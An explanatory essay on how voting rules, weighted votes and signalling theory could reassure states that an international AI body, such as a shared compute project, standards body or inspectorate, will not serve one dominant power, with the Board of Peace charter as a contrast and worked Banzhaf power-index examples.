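# Voting and decision rules that reassure states an international AI body will not serve one power

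## What would it mean for an AI body to favour one power?

States sometimes give an international organisation a shared task, such as setting aviation safety rules or building a particle accelerator. The founding treaty usually sets the decision rules, which determine who may vote, how much each vote counts, and how many votes a proposal needs. Many scholars and officials now want similar organisations for artificial intelligence (AI). LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by specialists in AI law, covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies and lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions.

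The members of an AI body would be very unequal. One of them, the leading power, could dominate the body if nothing stopped it. The other states would therefore want reassurance, meaning good reason to expect that the leading power will not exploit them.

Members can be treated unequally without being exploited. If a member supplies two thirds of the chips in a shared data centre and receives two thirds of the computing time, its share matches its contribution. Exploitation begins when that member can take more than the agreed terms allow, or can change the terms after the others have contributed and given up their alternatives. The form this takes depends on what the body does.

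### Owning, standard-setting and inspecting

A shared compute body owns or runs AI computing equipment or models for its members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. An "AI Safety Project" would give researchers computing time and access to models, much as the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER bring scientists together around one expensive machine.

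The crudest way for the body to favour one power would be to give that power's teams priority in using its scarce chips, leaving less computing time for others. Less visibly, the leading power's companies might see a new model months before anyone else, or win the contracts to supply the equipment. Ho and colleagues warn that powerful general-purpose models have dangerous uses, so the body would need to restrict who receives them. Outsiders might be unable to tell a refusal on safety grounds from one meant to keep a rival behind. Ho and colleagues also suggest offering access as a reward to countries that accept AI regulation, which would give whoever decides on access influence over other members' domestic law.

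In a standards body, members agree on technical or safety rules for AI. The nearest precedents are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. A standard can favour one country's firms without naming them. It might require a safety test that only the leading power's laboratories have the tools to run, or documents that that power's companies already produce for their own regulator. Such a standard would become a trade barrier if states closed their markets to AI from countries without a certificate. Ho and colleagues compare this option with the way states deny their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification.

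One central standards body may be easier to capture than several. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that lobbyists need to work on only one target. However, they add that when there are many small bodies, only powerful states can afford to send delegates to all of them.

An inspectorate checks whether states or companies keep to the agreed rules. Its methods could range from collecting members' own reports to inspecting large data centres, partly on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Favouritism would mean inspecting the leading power's rivals often and its own facilities rarely, or quietly passing inspectors' findings to its intelligence services. Ho and colleagues expect some states to hesitate because inspections could expose state secrets to adversaries.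 They think security protocols and automated monitoring would reduce the danger, but states would still have to negotiate the arrangements, and such negotiations often fail.

One organisation may do several of these jobs. Ho and colleagues, for example, assign both standards and monitoring to one body. This is efficient, but a state that controlled the body could write a rule and then choose whom to inspect under it.

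### Who has the computing power

Companies need many specialised chips to train and run advanced AI, so a state's share of computing power, or compute, is a fair guide to whether it could dominate a shared body. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects his country to hold 80% of the world's compute by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

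Other estimates show a smaller gap. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the American share of global computing capacity at 46% and the Chinese share at 21%. His figures seem to cover computing in general, which gives more weight to China's many weaker machines. Similarly, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but less than 10% of their computing power. Smuggling adds uncertainty, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total. Even on Wu's figures, the United States has more than twice China's computing capacity.

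Most of this equipment belongs to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. The US government's strength in any negotiation would therefore rest largely on its legal authority over private firms. Poleg, working from Epoch's database of notable models, finds that developers in the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train them. However, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. One bottleneck lies elsewhere, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes.

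These figures also affect each state's outside option, meaning what it can achieve by staying out of a body or leaving it. The United States could carry on alone. Most other states would have to buy American or Chinese technology or build their own at great expense. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an estimate that Europe would need close to $600 billion over ten years to become self-sufficient in cloud computing and AI. It also reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called in September 2026 for countries such as India, Brazil and Canada, along with the Gulf states, to pool their computing power. Such a body would still have a leading power, though a different one. In ITER, for example, the European Union has about 45% of the votes and no other member has much more than 10%.

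### The decision rules

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal compare institutions along five dimensions: membership, the scope of issues covered, the centralisation of tasks, control, and flexibility when circumstances change. They place voting under control, along with how officials are elected and how members finance the body. This broader view of control matters because a state can also control a body through money, staff or territory. On voting, Koremenos and colleagues ask whether all members have equal votes, whether a minority can block a decision, and how large a majority is needed.

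Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, look at voting more closely. They too use five dimensions, which appear in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that also supplies most of the examples below. They ask:

- whether each state has one vote or votes carry different weights;
- how strong the voting rule is, from simple majority up to consensus;
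- whether states vote in separate groups that must each approve;
- how much authority the voting body has, and in particular whether its decisions bind;
- whether different types of decision need different majorities.

The table follows the first three of these, starting with how many votes each member has.

| Rule | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Every member's vote counts the same | The UN General Assembly |
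| Weighted voting | Members hold different numbers of votes, usually by contribution or size | In the World Bank, votes depend mainly on shares of the bank's capital |
| Weight cap | No member may hold more than a set share of the votes | A state that supplies 70% of a body's chips gets at most 30% of its votes (an invented case) |
| Simple majority | A proposal needs more than half of the votes | Ordinary decisions of the World Health Organization (WHO) |
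| Qualified majority | A proposal needs a set share above one half | The WHO needs two thirds to amend its constitution |
| Consensus | A proposal passes if no member present formally objects | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, approves its key documents this way |
| Unanimity | A proposal passes only if every member votes for it | ITER admits new members only by unanimity |
| Veto | One member can stop a decision alone | Each permanent member of the UN Security Council, on resolutions of substance |
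| Double majority | A proposal must pass two counts at once | The Council of the European Union normally needs 55% of member states, with 65% of the EU's population |
| Chamber voting | Members sit in groups, and each group must approve or can block | In the Council of the International Seabed Authority, groups of states with a shared interest can block decisions |

A member's silence lets a proposal pass under consensus but blocks it under unanimity. A body's charter may not show how it decides in practice, because almost all international organisations have an official voting rule but many often decide without a vote (Lockwood Payton 2010).

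A state can also have a veto that the treaty does not explicitly grant. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires 85% of votes to amend its articles, so any member with more than 15% can block an amendment. Only the United States has that large a share. Researchers use measures called power indices to calculate how much actual influence a share of votes gives a member.

The last two questions on Posner and Sykes's list matter a good deal for AI. A standards body that only issues recommendations can do less harm to an outvoted member than a body that can cut off access to compute. A single organisation can also require larger majorities for decisions with higher stakes. For example, the IMF requires a 70% majority for investment decisions and 85% for changes to members' quotas, which largely determine their votes.

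Posner and Sykes explain the choice of voting threshold as a trade-off between decision costs, which are the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement, and exploitation costs, which fall on members that the others outvote. A higher threshold lowers the risk of exploitation but slows decisions. In a body of ten equal members, a simple majority lets six overrule four, and a four-fifths rule lets eight overrule two. Under unanimity no member can be overruled, but a single reluctant government can hold up any decision.

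That relation depends on equal votes. Suppose a worldwide compute body distributed votes in proportion to compute. With 72% of the votes, the United States could alone pass any proposal that needed a simple majority or two thirds. A 75% threshold would require it to find a partner with another 3% of the votes, which would not be hard. It could also block any proposal under all three thresholds. A high threshold would therefore protect small members much less than it does when votes are equal.

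### Attracting the leading power and reassuring the rest

Under one state, one vote, the United States would have one of 193 votes in a body with the UN's membership, while supplying most of the equipment. Washington would be unlikely to accept that. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a recurring dispute in which rich states demand votes to match their contributions and poor states appeal to the equality of sovereign states. In the IMF the contributors largely prevailed, and high-income countries hold 70% of the votes (Druschke and Nievas, 2026).

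The central tension in designing an AI body is that a rule strong enough to reassure other states may keep the leading power out, while weakening it to bring that power in may not reassure the others. Cihon and colleagues describe a closely related dilemma between breadth and depth, in which a treaty seldom has both wide membership and demanding commitments. They expect this dilemma to be severe in AI, where the leading developers include powerful states that may be the most averse to global regulation. Concessions do not reliably solve the problem. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway.

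The other side of the dilemma is that a powerful state may stay out, as the United States did from the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. The Authority's Council has four chambers, an arrangement that gives collective vetoes to investors in deep-sea mining, to major consumers of the minerals and to their producers (Braeuninger and Koenig 2000). The revised treaty would also guarantee the United States a seat. But the United States could not use a chamber's veto alone, and a critic in UNCLOS Debate's *Voting peculiarities of ITLOS do not inspire confidence* called the changes inadequate for that reason. Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out because the developing countries would not accept weighted voting.

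When the UN Security Council was founded, the great powers insisted on their vetoes, and the other states insisted on a supermajority, now nine votes out of fifteen, so that the great powers could not act without outside support. The supermajority protects the other states against unwelcome decisions, but it does not help them when they need the Council to act and a permanent member refuses. In a body that allocates compute, that limit could matter every day, for example if the leading power already had the chips on its soil and preferred to leave their allocation unchanged.

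Posner and Sykes think such difficulties are more intellectual than political at root, because nobody has found a conventional voting system that allows efficient decisions and also protects every member's legitimate interests. For AI, the difficulty seems to be political as well. A weight cap, a double majority or chamber voting could in principle give the leading power a large say and still require it to win the consent of others, but it is unclear whether that power would accept such a rule when it could manage well enough alone.

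Weaker states may be able to protect themselves by leaving as well as by voting. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that they join organisations they do not control when the treaty lets them leave freely, which limits what they can lose if policy turns against them. This could work reasonably well in a standards body, since a state that leaves can write its own rules, though it would lose some trade. A state that has helped fund a shared data centre in another country is in a worse position, because it cannot take the chips with it when it leaves.

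## Why would a powerful state bind itself, and when do others believe it?

A state that helps pay for a data centre in another country has to decide beforehand whether to trust the leading power. The leading power may intend to treat its partners fairly, but it cannot show this by promising to, because a power that planned to exploit them would make the same promise. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, though mostly in relation to wars, alliances and arms races.

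### Restraint as a bargain

Ikenberry (2001), in *After Victory*, asks what the winners of major wars do with their new power. A winner can dominate weaker states or abandon them, and they have reason to fear both. Ikenberry describes a third option, a bargain in which the winner accepts limits on how it uses its power. It does this by joining alliances and organisations that commit it in advance and give the others a say, which he calls strategic restraint. In return, the weaker states accept its leadership, so it has less need to coerce them. The winner's lead will probably shrink as the others recover, but the rules it wrote while it was strong may still be in force and work in its favour.

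Ikenberry's main case is the United States after 1945. It alone had the atomic bomb, and its economy was far larger than those of its exhausted allies. Yet it helped found the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank and then NATO, through which it constantly consulted weaker governments. He thinks democracy made this commitment more believable, because foreign governments could follow the debates in Washington, lobby Congress and anticipate changes in policy. Britain had tried something similar in 1815, but its partners were autocracies and the resulting arrangement was looser. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson designed the League of Nations but then failed to win the US Senate's approval. Ikenberry's theory predicts that institutions will be most binding where one state is far more powerful than the others and the states involved are democracies.

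The United States only partly restrained itself after 1945. It kept a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the IMF to block amendments, although it later accepted a cap on its votes in the satellite organisation Intelsat.

The argument is harder to apply to AI. A power has a reason to fix the rules early if it expects its lead to shrink, but the American share of new AI compute has been rising. A government that expects to be stronger in five years may prefer to wait. But the United States might doubt that its lead will last, or need something now that only other states can supply, such as their agreement to common safety rules. Ikenberry's bargain would then make sense even at the height of American strength.

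### Costs before and costs after

Ikenberry's account leaves open how weaker states can tell real restraint from a show of it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), the usual starting point, distinguishes two ways for leaders to make themselves believed. They can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they break their word. For example, a president who publicly pledges to defend an ally will look weak to voters if he then backs down. Leaders can also send a sunk cost signal, which means accepting a loss in advance that they can't recover, whatever happens afterwards. Fearon's example is mobilising troops.

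The United States both tied its hands and sank costs during the Cold War. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Introduction* that Washington had to convince people that it would go to war over distant interests, and that in the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed tied hands as the solution. The American garrison in West Berlin is the standard illustration. It was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but no president could easily have stayed out of a war that began with the deaths of American soldiers. The garrison was also a sunk cost, because it cost money every year.

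Fearon's model predicts that leaders will not bluff by sending either kind of signal and then giving way when challenged. It also predicts that they do better on average by tying their hands. This makes war more likely, however, because a leader with tied hands cannot retreat. Statements that leaders can make and abandon without loss should not change anyone's mind.

Fearon's leaders want to show that they are willing to fight, but a leading power that wants partners has to show that it will behave well. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, adapts both mechanisms to this problem. In her model, state A decides whether to join an institution, and state B then decides whether to cooperate with A. If B cooperates, A can keep the bargain or renege. B cannot tell whether A is reliable or unreliable. The two types differ only in how much they gain from lasting cooperation.

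To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a reliable A gains 7 from cooperation, an unreliable A gains 3, and either gains 10 by reneging. Without an institution, both types would renege, so B stays away. If an institution imposes a penalty of 8 for reneging, reneging yields only 2, and even the unreliable type prefers to cooperate. Martin calls this a strong commitment. With a penalty of 5, reneging yields 5, so the reliable type cooperates but the unreliable type would still renege. This is a weak commitment, and Martin thinks most real institutions are of this kind. She cites Brett Ashley Leeds's finding that alliance members break their commitments in wartime about a quarter of the time.

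Under a weak commitment, B's decision to cooperate depends on how likely it thinks A is to be reliable. Suppose B gains 2 if A keeps the bargain and loses 6 if A reneges. Under Martin's formula, B cooperates only if it thinks the chance that A is reliable is above 6/(2+6), or 75%. A gives up nothing by joining, so both reliable and unreliable types join, and B learns nothing from seeing A join.

An entry cost can change this. The table shows what each type of A would gain from joining if B then cooperated, with the penalty still at 5.

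| Entry cost | Reliable A | Unreliable A | Who finds it worth joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Both |
| 6 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Only the reliable type |
| 8 | 7 − 8 = −1 | 5 − 8 = −3 | Neither |

At a cost of 6, only a reliable state joins, so B can infer from joining that the state is reliable. At 8, neither type joins. At 4, the result depends on B's prior belief. If B initially thinks the state is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, the unreliable type joins one time in three and B cooperates four times in five. Cooperation is then possible, but B sometimes cooperates with an unreliable state and is worse off for it.

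Martin concludes that the size of the entry cost must be set carefully, which is hard because nobody knows these payoffs in real life. Money is also a poor entry cost for a very rich state. A fee of a few billion dollars would hardly distinguish a fair leading power from an exploitative one if the prize were control of the world's main AI project.

Accepting a voting limit can help show a leading power's intentions, because the limit restricts an exploitative power more than a fair one. A fair power would rarely need to force through a proposal that most members opposed, whereas an exploitative one would lose what it joined to get. But a fair power may also have reasons to refuse. The limit may bring delays and let partners withhold their consent until they get a favour, and the power may worry that a majority will vote to spend its money or share its secrets. Refusing a voting limit is therefore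 weak evidence of bad intentions.

### Gestures that an exploiter would avoid

Andrew Kydd studied reassurance in the article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, and an untrustworthy state prefers to take advantage. Each side knows only its own type, so two trustworthy states can end up in an arms race because neither dares to disarm first.

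In Kydd's model, two states deal with each other twice, first over something small and then over something large. A state can make a concession in the first round to win trust for the second. But an untrustworthy state might make the same concession to lull its rival. If it expects to gain 10 by betraying its rival later, it will give up 3 now. The concession has to be big enough to make this deception unprofitable, but small enough for a trustworthy state to risk. Kydd's central result is that such a concession exists if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

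Kydd applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who needed to persuade the West that the Soviet Union had changed. His 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests impressed few people in Washington. But in the INF Treaty of 1987, he agreed to destroy more missiles than the Americans did and to let foreign inspectors watch. He withdrew from Afghanistan, announced in 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops, and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. Each step was harder to dismiss than the one before, because a Soviet leader planning to attack the West would have been unlikely to give up his forward positions. This pattern fits the theory, which predicts that larger sacrifices build more trust and that reassurance can succeed even between states that begin with very little trust.

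Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reported strong support, although their participants did not have a country's security at stake. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment with a representative sample of the American public, found that people readily took another state's aggressive acts as proof of hostility but doubted its friendly ones. If officials share this bias, a leading power may need to give up more than the model implies.

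In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), Alexander Thompson asks why the United States, which could fight alone, so often seeks approval from the UN Security Council before using force. He argues that the Council's approval gives other countries information. Its members have differing interests and some distrust the United States, so their consent suggests that the operation has limited aims. The United States also accepts delay and a narrower mandate to get that consent, which a power seeking conquest would be reluctant to do. Foreign leaders draw conclusions about American intentions, while foreign publics, who know less about the details, learn that the policy is probably not reckless.

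The Gulf War is his main case. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the administration of George H. W. Bush spent months assembling support. The UN Security Council then authorised force by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. A wide coalition joined, and allies paid most of the bill. The mandate was to free Kuwait, and American forces stopped without marching on Baghdad. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's authorisation, and even Turkey, a NATO ally, refused to let American troops attack from its territory. In Martin's summary of the argument, international support for using force comes to depend closely on the Council's approval.

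Thompson's theory also predicts that approval from a group of like-minded states carries less information. Outsiders would therefore see an AI body's safety rule or access decision that Washington backed as more trustworthy if members with different interests could have blocked it. A body made up only of close American allies would find it harder to provide this reassurance, however carefully it designed its voting rules.

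### What a rule reveals and what it blocks

The theories so far mix two effects of a decision rule. A rule can reveal a powerful state's intentions, because an exploitative state would refuse to accept it. It can also make those intentions matter less, because it stops such a state from exploiting others.

If a joining state gains 2 from fair treatment, loses 6 from exploitation and gets zero from staying out, then joining brings it 2(1 − *r*) − 6*r* on average, where *r* is the risk of exploitation. This is at least zero only if *r* is no more than 2/(2+6), or 25%. The risk is the chance that the leading power is exploitative multiplied by the chance that an exploitative power could evade the rule. If the joining state puts the first chance at 50%, it can accept at most a 50% chance of evasion, since half of a half is a quarter.

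Blocking lowers the second number, the chance of evasion. A well-designed double majority, for instance, might reduce it from 80% to 40%, which would cut the total risk from 40% to 20%. The state would then join even though its opinion of the leading power had not improved.

Revealing intentions lowers the first number, the chance that the leading power is exploitative. Suppose that every fair power would accept the rule but only half of the exploitative ones would. Out of 100 possible leading powers, all 50 fair ones accept, and so do 25 of the 50 exploitative ones. Once the joining state sees the leading power accept, it puts the chance of exploitative intentions at 25 in 75, or one third. It can then accept the risk of joining even if an exploitative power could evade the rule three times in four. If only a third of exploitative powers would accept, the chance falls to a quarter, and the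 state could join even if the rule blocked nothing.

That last case is unlikely to arise from a voting rule alone. An exploitative power has no reason to refuse a rule it can easily evade, so its acceptance tells partners nothing about whether it is reliable. Acceptance of a very strong rule may also reveal little. In Martin's strong commitment, even the unreliable state joins, because honest cooperation is still worth something to it. Its partners are safe while the rule holds, but they do not know whether the state is reliable and may be exploited if the rule lapses. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* finds a similar tension in ordinary diplomacy, where the policies that best induce cooperation now can make it harder to build trust for later.

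The example also generously assumes that an exploitative power will treat its partners fairly if its plans fail. It might instead obstruct the body until nothing gets done. If the joining state then gets nothing, it can accept at most a one-in-three chance of evasion. If it also loses the 1 it has already spent on the project, the limit falls to one in five. This matters a lot for a shared compute body, where members pay for buildings and chips years before they receive anything.

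The acceptable risk also depends on the size of the possible loss. A state that stood to lose only 2 could accept a 50% risk of exploitation, so it could join at even odds without any protection from the rules. A state joining a standards body that issues recommendations may be in roughly this position. A state that closed down its own AI programme to join a common one might lose 14 or more, which would lower the acceptable risk to 12.5% or less.

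Research on existing treaties suggests that commitments can select states that would comply anyway, and can also constrain the states that make them. Under Article VIII of the IMF's treaty, states promise not to restrict payments or discriminate among currencies. Jana von Stein, whose work Martin reviews, found that the states that signed up were those that could comply easily anyway, and that the promise itself added little constraint. Investment treaties between pairs of countries seem to work by constraining states. Yoram Haftel found that foreign investment rose only after both sides had ratified a treaty, which suggests that investors responded more to the binding obligation than to the signature. Neither finding concerns voting rules, but together they give reason to ask whether a proposed rule is meant to select willing states or to constrain those that join.

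### The realist objection

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that a rule can do either job when the stakes are high. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that the strongest states create institutions to suit themselves, and that these institutions have little independent effect on how those states behave. On this view, NATO reflected the balance of power between the two superpowers, and that balance kept the peace in Europe. States also worry about being cheated and about relative gains, because a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow.

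Replying in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin agree that states pursue their own interests and that power shapes institutions, but ask why governments would spend so much effort on institutions that made no difference. They argue that institutions can provide information about what others are doing, make agreements easier to reach and make promises more credible. They think relative gains matter only under some conditions, and that an institution can help by showing members how the gains are being divided. Mearsheimer answered the same year that great powers invest in institutions because they find them useful tools, which is compatible with his theory.

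Part of the disagreement is about how pessimistic a state should be. Offensive realism, a branch of the school, holds that states must assume the worst about one another. In the example, the joining state would treat the leading power as certain to be exploitative. No gesture could reassure it, so the revealing effect would vanish. Yet it would still join if it thought the power could evade the rule at most a quarter of the time. To argue that it would stay out, the pessimist must therefore also claim that rules cannot restrain a strong state because nobody can enforce them.

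Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, raises this second doubt about Ikenberry's book. He praises its account of restraint by victorious powers but is sceptical that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the World Trade Organization explain that restraint. Ikenberry expects the most binding where one state is furthest ahead, but that is where other states are least able to punish it for breaking its commitments. Ikenberry answers that institutions become harder to leave over time because officials, companies and armed forces build their routines around them, and a government that leaves has to disrupt those routines too.

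The 2003 Iraq War was an awkward test of institutional restraint, and *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) revisits it along with the rise of China. The Security Council did not stop the invasion, as Schweller would have expected. But the United States had fewer partners and paid a far larger share of the cost than in 1991, as Thompson would have expected. Martin's idea of weak commitment fits this record best, because it holds that an institution can impose penalties for misconduct that a state may still choose to accept. Martin adds that states may prefer weak commitments, since very harsh penalties could drive members out when circumstances change.

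For AI, the objection is probably strongest where a shared project would have military value. A leading power might then refuse to share a model even on terms that benefited everyone, because a partner could use it to close the gap. Its partners would have to ask whether a power with a decisive technological advantage would care about the consequences of breaking a rule. The objection is much weaker for a body that agrees on safety tests, where members gain less by breaking the rules and can retaliate in kind.

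### The Board of Peace as a contrast

The Board of Peace is a recent example of an organisation whose charter grants equal votes but imposes very little restraint. The UN Security Council endorsed it in November 2025, in Resolution 2803, to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza after the war there, and US President Donald Trump launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026) reports that the White House did not publish the charter or a list of signatories at the ceremony. Its legal analysis relies on the text in *Full text* (Magid, 2026), which Magid obtained from the invitations and verified.

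Article 3.1 gives each member state one vote and lets a majority of those present and voting take decisions. It then makes every decision subject to the approval of the chairman, who is Trump. The Board has 28 members, so 27 of them could vote for a proposal and it would still fail. The chairman's other powers make the votes matter even less:

- He alone invites states to join, and he can renew or end their membership after three years. States that pay more than $1 billion in cash in the first year are exempt from this limit.
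- He can expel a member unless two thirds of the states object, which in a body of 28 means 19 of them.
- He picks and can dismiss the Executive Board, which sets the agenda, and he must approve that agenda.
- He can issue resolutions by himself, and he can dissolve the Board.
- He has the final say on what the charter means, and members cannot amend it without him.

Trump holds these powers personally and, as Just Security points out, would apparently keep them after leaving the White House. He also chooses his successor, and the Executive Board can remove him against his will only by unanimously declaring him incapacitated. Under a future president, the United States could therefore be in the same position as the other members.

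By these theories, the charter does almost nothing to reassure other states. A chairman who meant to exploit them would also accept it, so his acceptance reveals nothing about his intentions, and the charter would not stop him. The $1 billion payment is a sunk cost, but it is paid by the joining states, whose intentions are not in doubt. Thompson's mechanism also fails, because outsiders learn little from the approval of members the chairman has selected and can remove.

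About 60 countries received invitations to the Board of Peace. Its website lists 28 members, including the United States, Israel, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Indonesia, Pakistan, Argentina and Belarus. Hungary and Bulgaria are the only members from the European Union, and the United States is the only member from the G7 group of rich democracies. Armenia's parliament approved the charter in October 2026 with 90 votes and eight abstentions, according to PAN.am's *Armenian parliament approves Board of Peace charter* (2026).

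The governments that declined gave several reasons, and only some of them concerned control:

- France feared that the Board would usurp the role of the UN. Its foreign ministry also complained of the "ambiguity" of the Board's scope, according to Better World Campaign's *The Board of Peace* (2026).
- Brazil worried that the Board would concentrate too much power in the American presidency.
- Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, said that membership would conflict with the constitution. This was probably a reference to Article 11, which permits limits on sovereignty only on equal terms with other states.
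- Slovenia called the Board a dangerous interference with the international order, and Sweden objected to the content of the text.
- Britain objected to the invitation to Vladimir Putin, and Ukraine said that it could hardly sit on a board with Russia.
- The Vatican said that the United Nations should manage such crises.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had agreed in principle to take part but would not pay for a permanent seat. Trump withdrew the invitation after Carney gave a speech at Davos about the end of the American-led order.

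The scope of the charter makes it hard to isolate the effect of the voting rule. The Security Council had authorised a transitional body for Gaza, with a mandate until the end of 2027. The charter does not mention Gaza, and Moitra (2026) argues in *The Charter of the Board of Peace* that it suggests a much broader role. Some governments might have stayed away for that reason even without the chairman's special powers.

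The number of states that join a body is a poor measure of how much its rules reassure them. The 27 states that joined Trump on these terms may have done so because they risked little. The charter makes funding voluntary, lets members leave at once by written notice, and does not oblige them to take part in missions. In the terms of the example, the possible loss was small, so they could accept a high risk of bad treatment. Many also had reasons to please Washington, or to avoid angering it. Trump threatened a 200% tariff on French wine and champagne after France signalled that it would refuse to join. In November 2026, The Jakarta Post's editorial *Time to exit Trump's BoP* (2026) urged President Prabowo Subianto to take Indonesia out of the Board, on the grounds that he "need no longer fear retaliation" after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections.

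What members contribute may be a better measure of their trust in the Board of Peace. In February 2026 the United States pledged $10 billion and nine other members pledged another $7 billion, but by May the Board's official account at the World Bank was still empty. Some members had paid much smaller sums into a separate account at a commercial bank. Five countries had also promised troops for Gaza, but at the end of November, according to NPR's *The latest from the Board of Peace* (2026), the Board was still trying to get an international force into the territory. Distrust of the chairman is only one possible reason, since Hamas had not disarmed and few governments would send soldiers into Gaza before it did. But a shared compute body would need members to hand over money and equipment at the start, and a charter like the Board's gives them little reason to do so.

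## How much control does a share of the votes give?

Members of the Board of Peace have equal votes but little control, because the chairman can overrule them. Even without such a chairman, a state's share of the votes can differ from its share of the power. Suppose three states hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs more than half of the total. No state can pass a proposal alone, but any two can pass one together. The state with 2 votes therefore has as much power as either of the others.

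Luxembourg had the opposite experience in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. From 1958 to 1972, its one vote in the Council of Ministers could never affect the outcome of a qualified-majority decision, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power*. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes. Because the other five members all had even numbers of votes, any group of them had either at least 12, which was enough without Luxembourg, or at most 10, which Luxembourg could raise only to 11.

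A state deciding whether to join an AI body would want to know how often its own vote could change a decision, and how often the leading power's could. Power indices measure both.

### Counting decisive votes

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose published the first scientific study of voting power in 1946. He began with the idea that a more powerful member ends up on the winning side more often. But if everyone votes at random, even a member with no influence will agree with the outcome half the time by luck. Penrose removed the luck by counting only the cases in which a member is decisive, meaning that it could reverse the outcome by changing its vote.

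In a body with *n* members, the others can divide into yes and no in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. Let *d* be the number of these in which the remaining member is decisive. The chance that it is decisive, if everyone votes independently and at random, is

Penrose measure = *d* / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at much the same method in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work. He wanted only to compare one voter's power with another's, so he divided by *D*, the sum of *d* for all members:

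normalised Banzhaf index = *d* / *D*

The members' indices add up to 100%, which makes them easy to set beside their shares of the votes.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different index in 1954, based on game theory. One way to calculate it is to imagine the members coming out in favour of a proposal one after another, in random order. At some point one of them completes the required majority. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is the one to do so:

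Shapley–Shubik index = the sum of *k*! (*n* − *k* − 1)! / *n*!

The sum covers the *d* cases in which the member is decisive, and *k* is the number of other members voting yes in each case. *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1, the number of orders in which *k* members can line up.

### An example with five members

Suppose the leading power in an AI body has 40 votes, two middle-sized members have 20 each, and two small members have 10 each. Under a simple majority, a proposal needs at least 51 of the 100 votes.

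The other four members can vote in 16 different combinations, and the leading power is decisive in 12 of them. It is not decisive if all four vote yes, because their 60 votes are enough without it. It is also not decisive if none of them votes yes, or if only one of the two small members does, because its votes then bring the total to 50 at most, which is too few to pass.

A middle-sized member is decisive when the others voting yes hold between 31 and 50 votes. This happens in four cases: the leading power alone, the leading power with either small member (two cases), and the other middle-sized member with both small ones. A small member is decisive in two cases, when the other small member votes yes with either the leading power or both middle-sized members. The sum *D* is 12 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 24. The leading power has 12/24, or 50%, of the power with 40% of the votes. Each middle-sized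 member has 17% of the power and each small one 8%.

A two-thirds rule requires 67 votes, which in practice means 70 because all the votes come in tens. The leading power now needs at least 30 votes from others, so it is no longer decisive in three of its 12 cases, those in which its only supporters are one middle-sized member or the two small ones. It becomes decisive in one new case, when all four other members vote in favour, because their 60 votes cannot pass anything without it. It is therefore decisive in 10 cases. The other members are decisive as often as before, so *D* is 22 and the leading power's index falls to 10/22, or 45%, even though it now has a veto.

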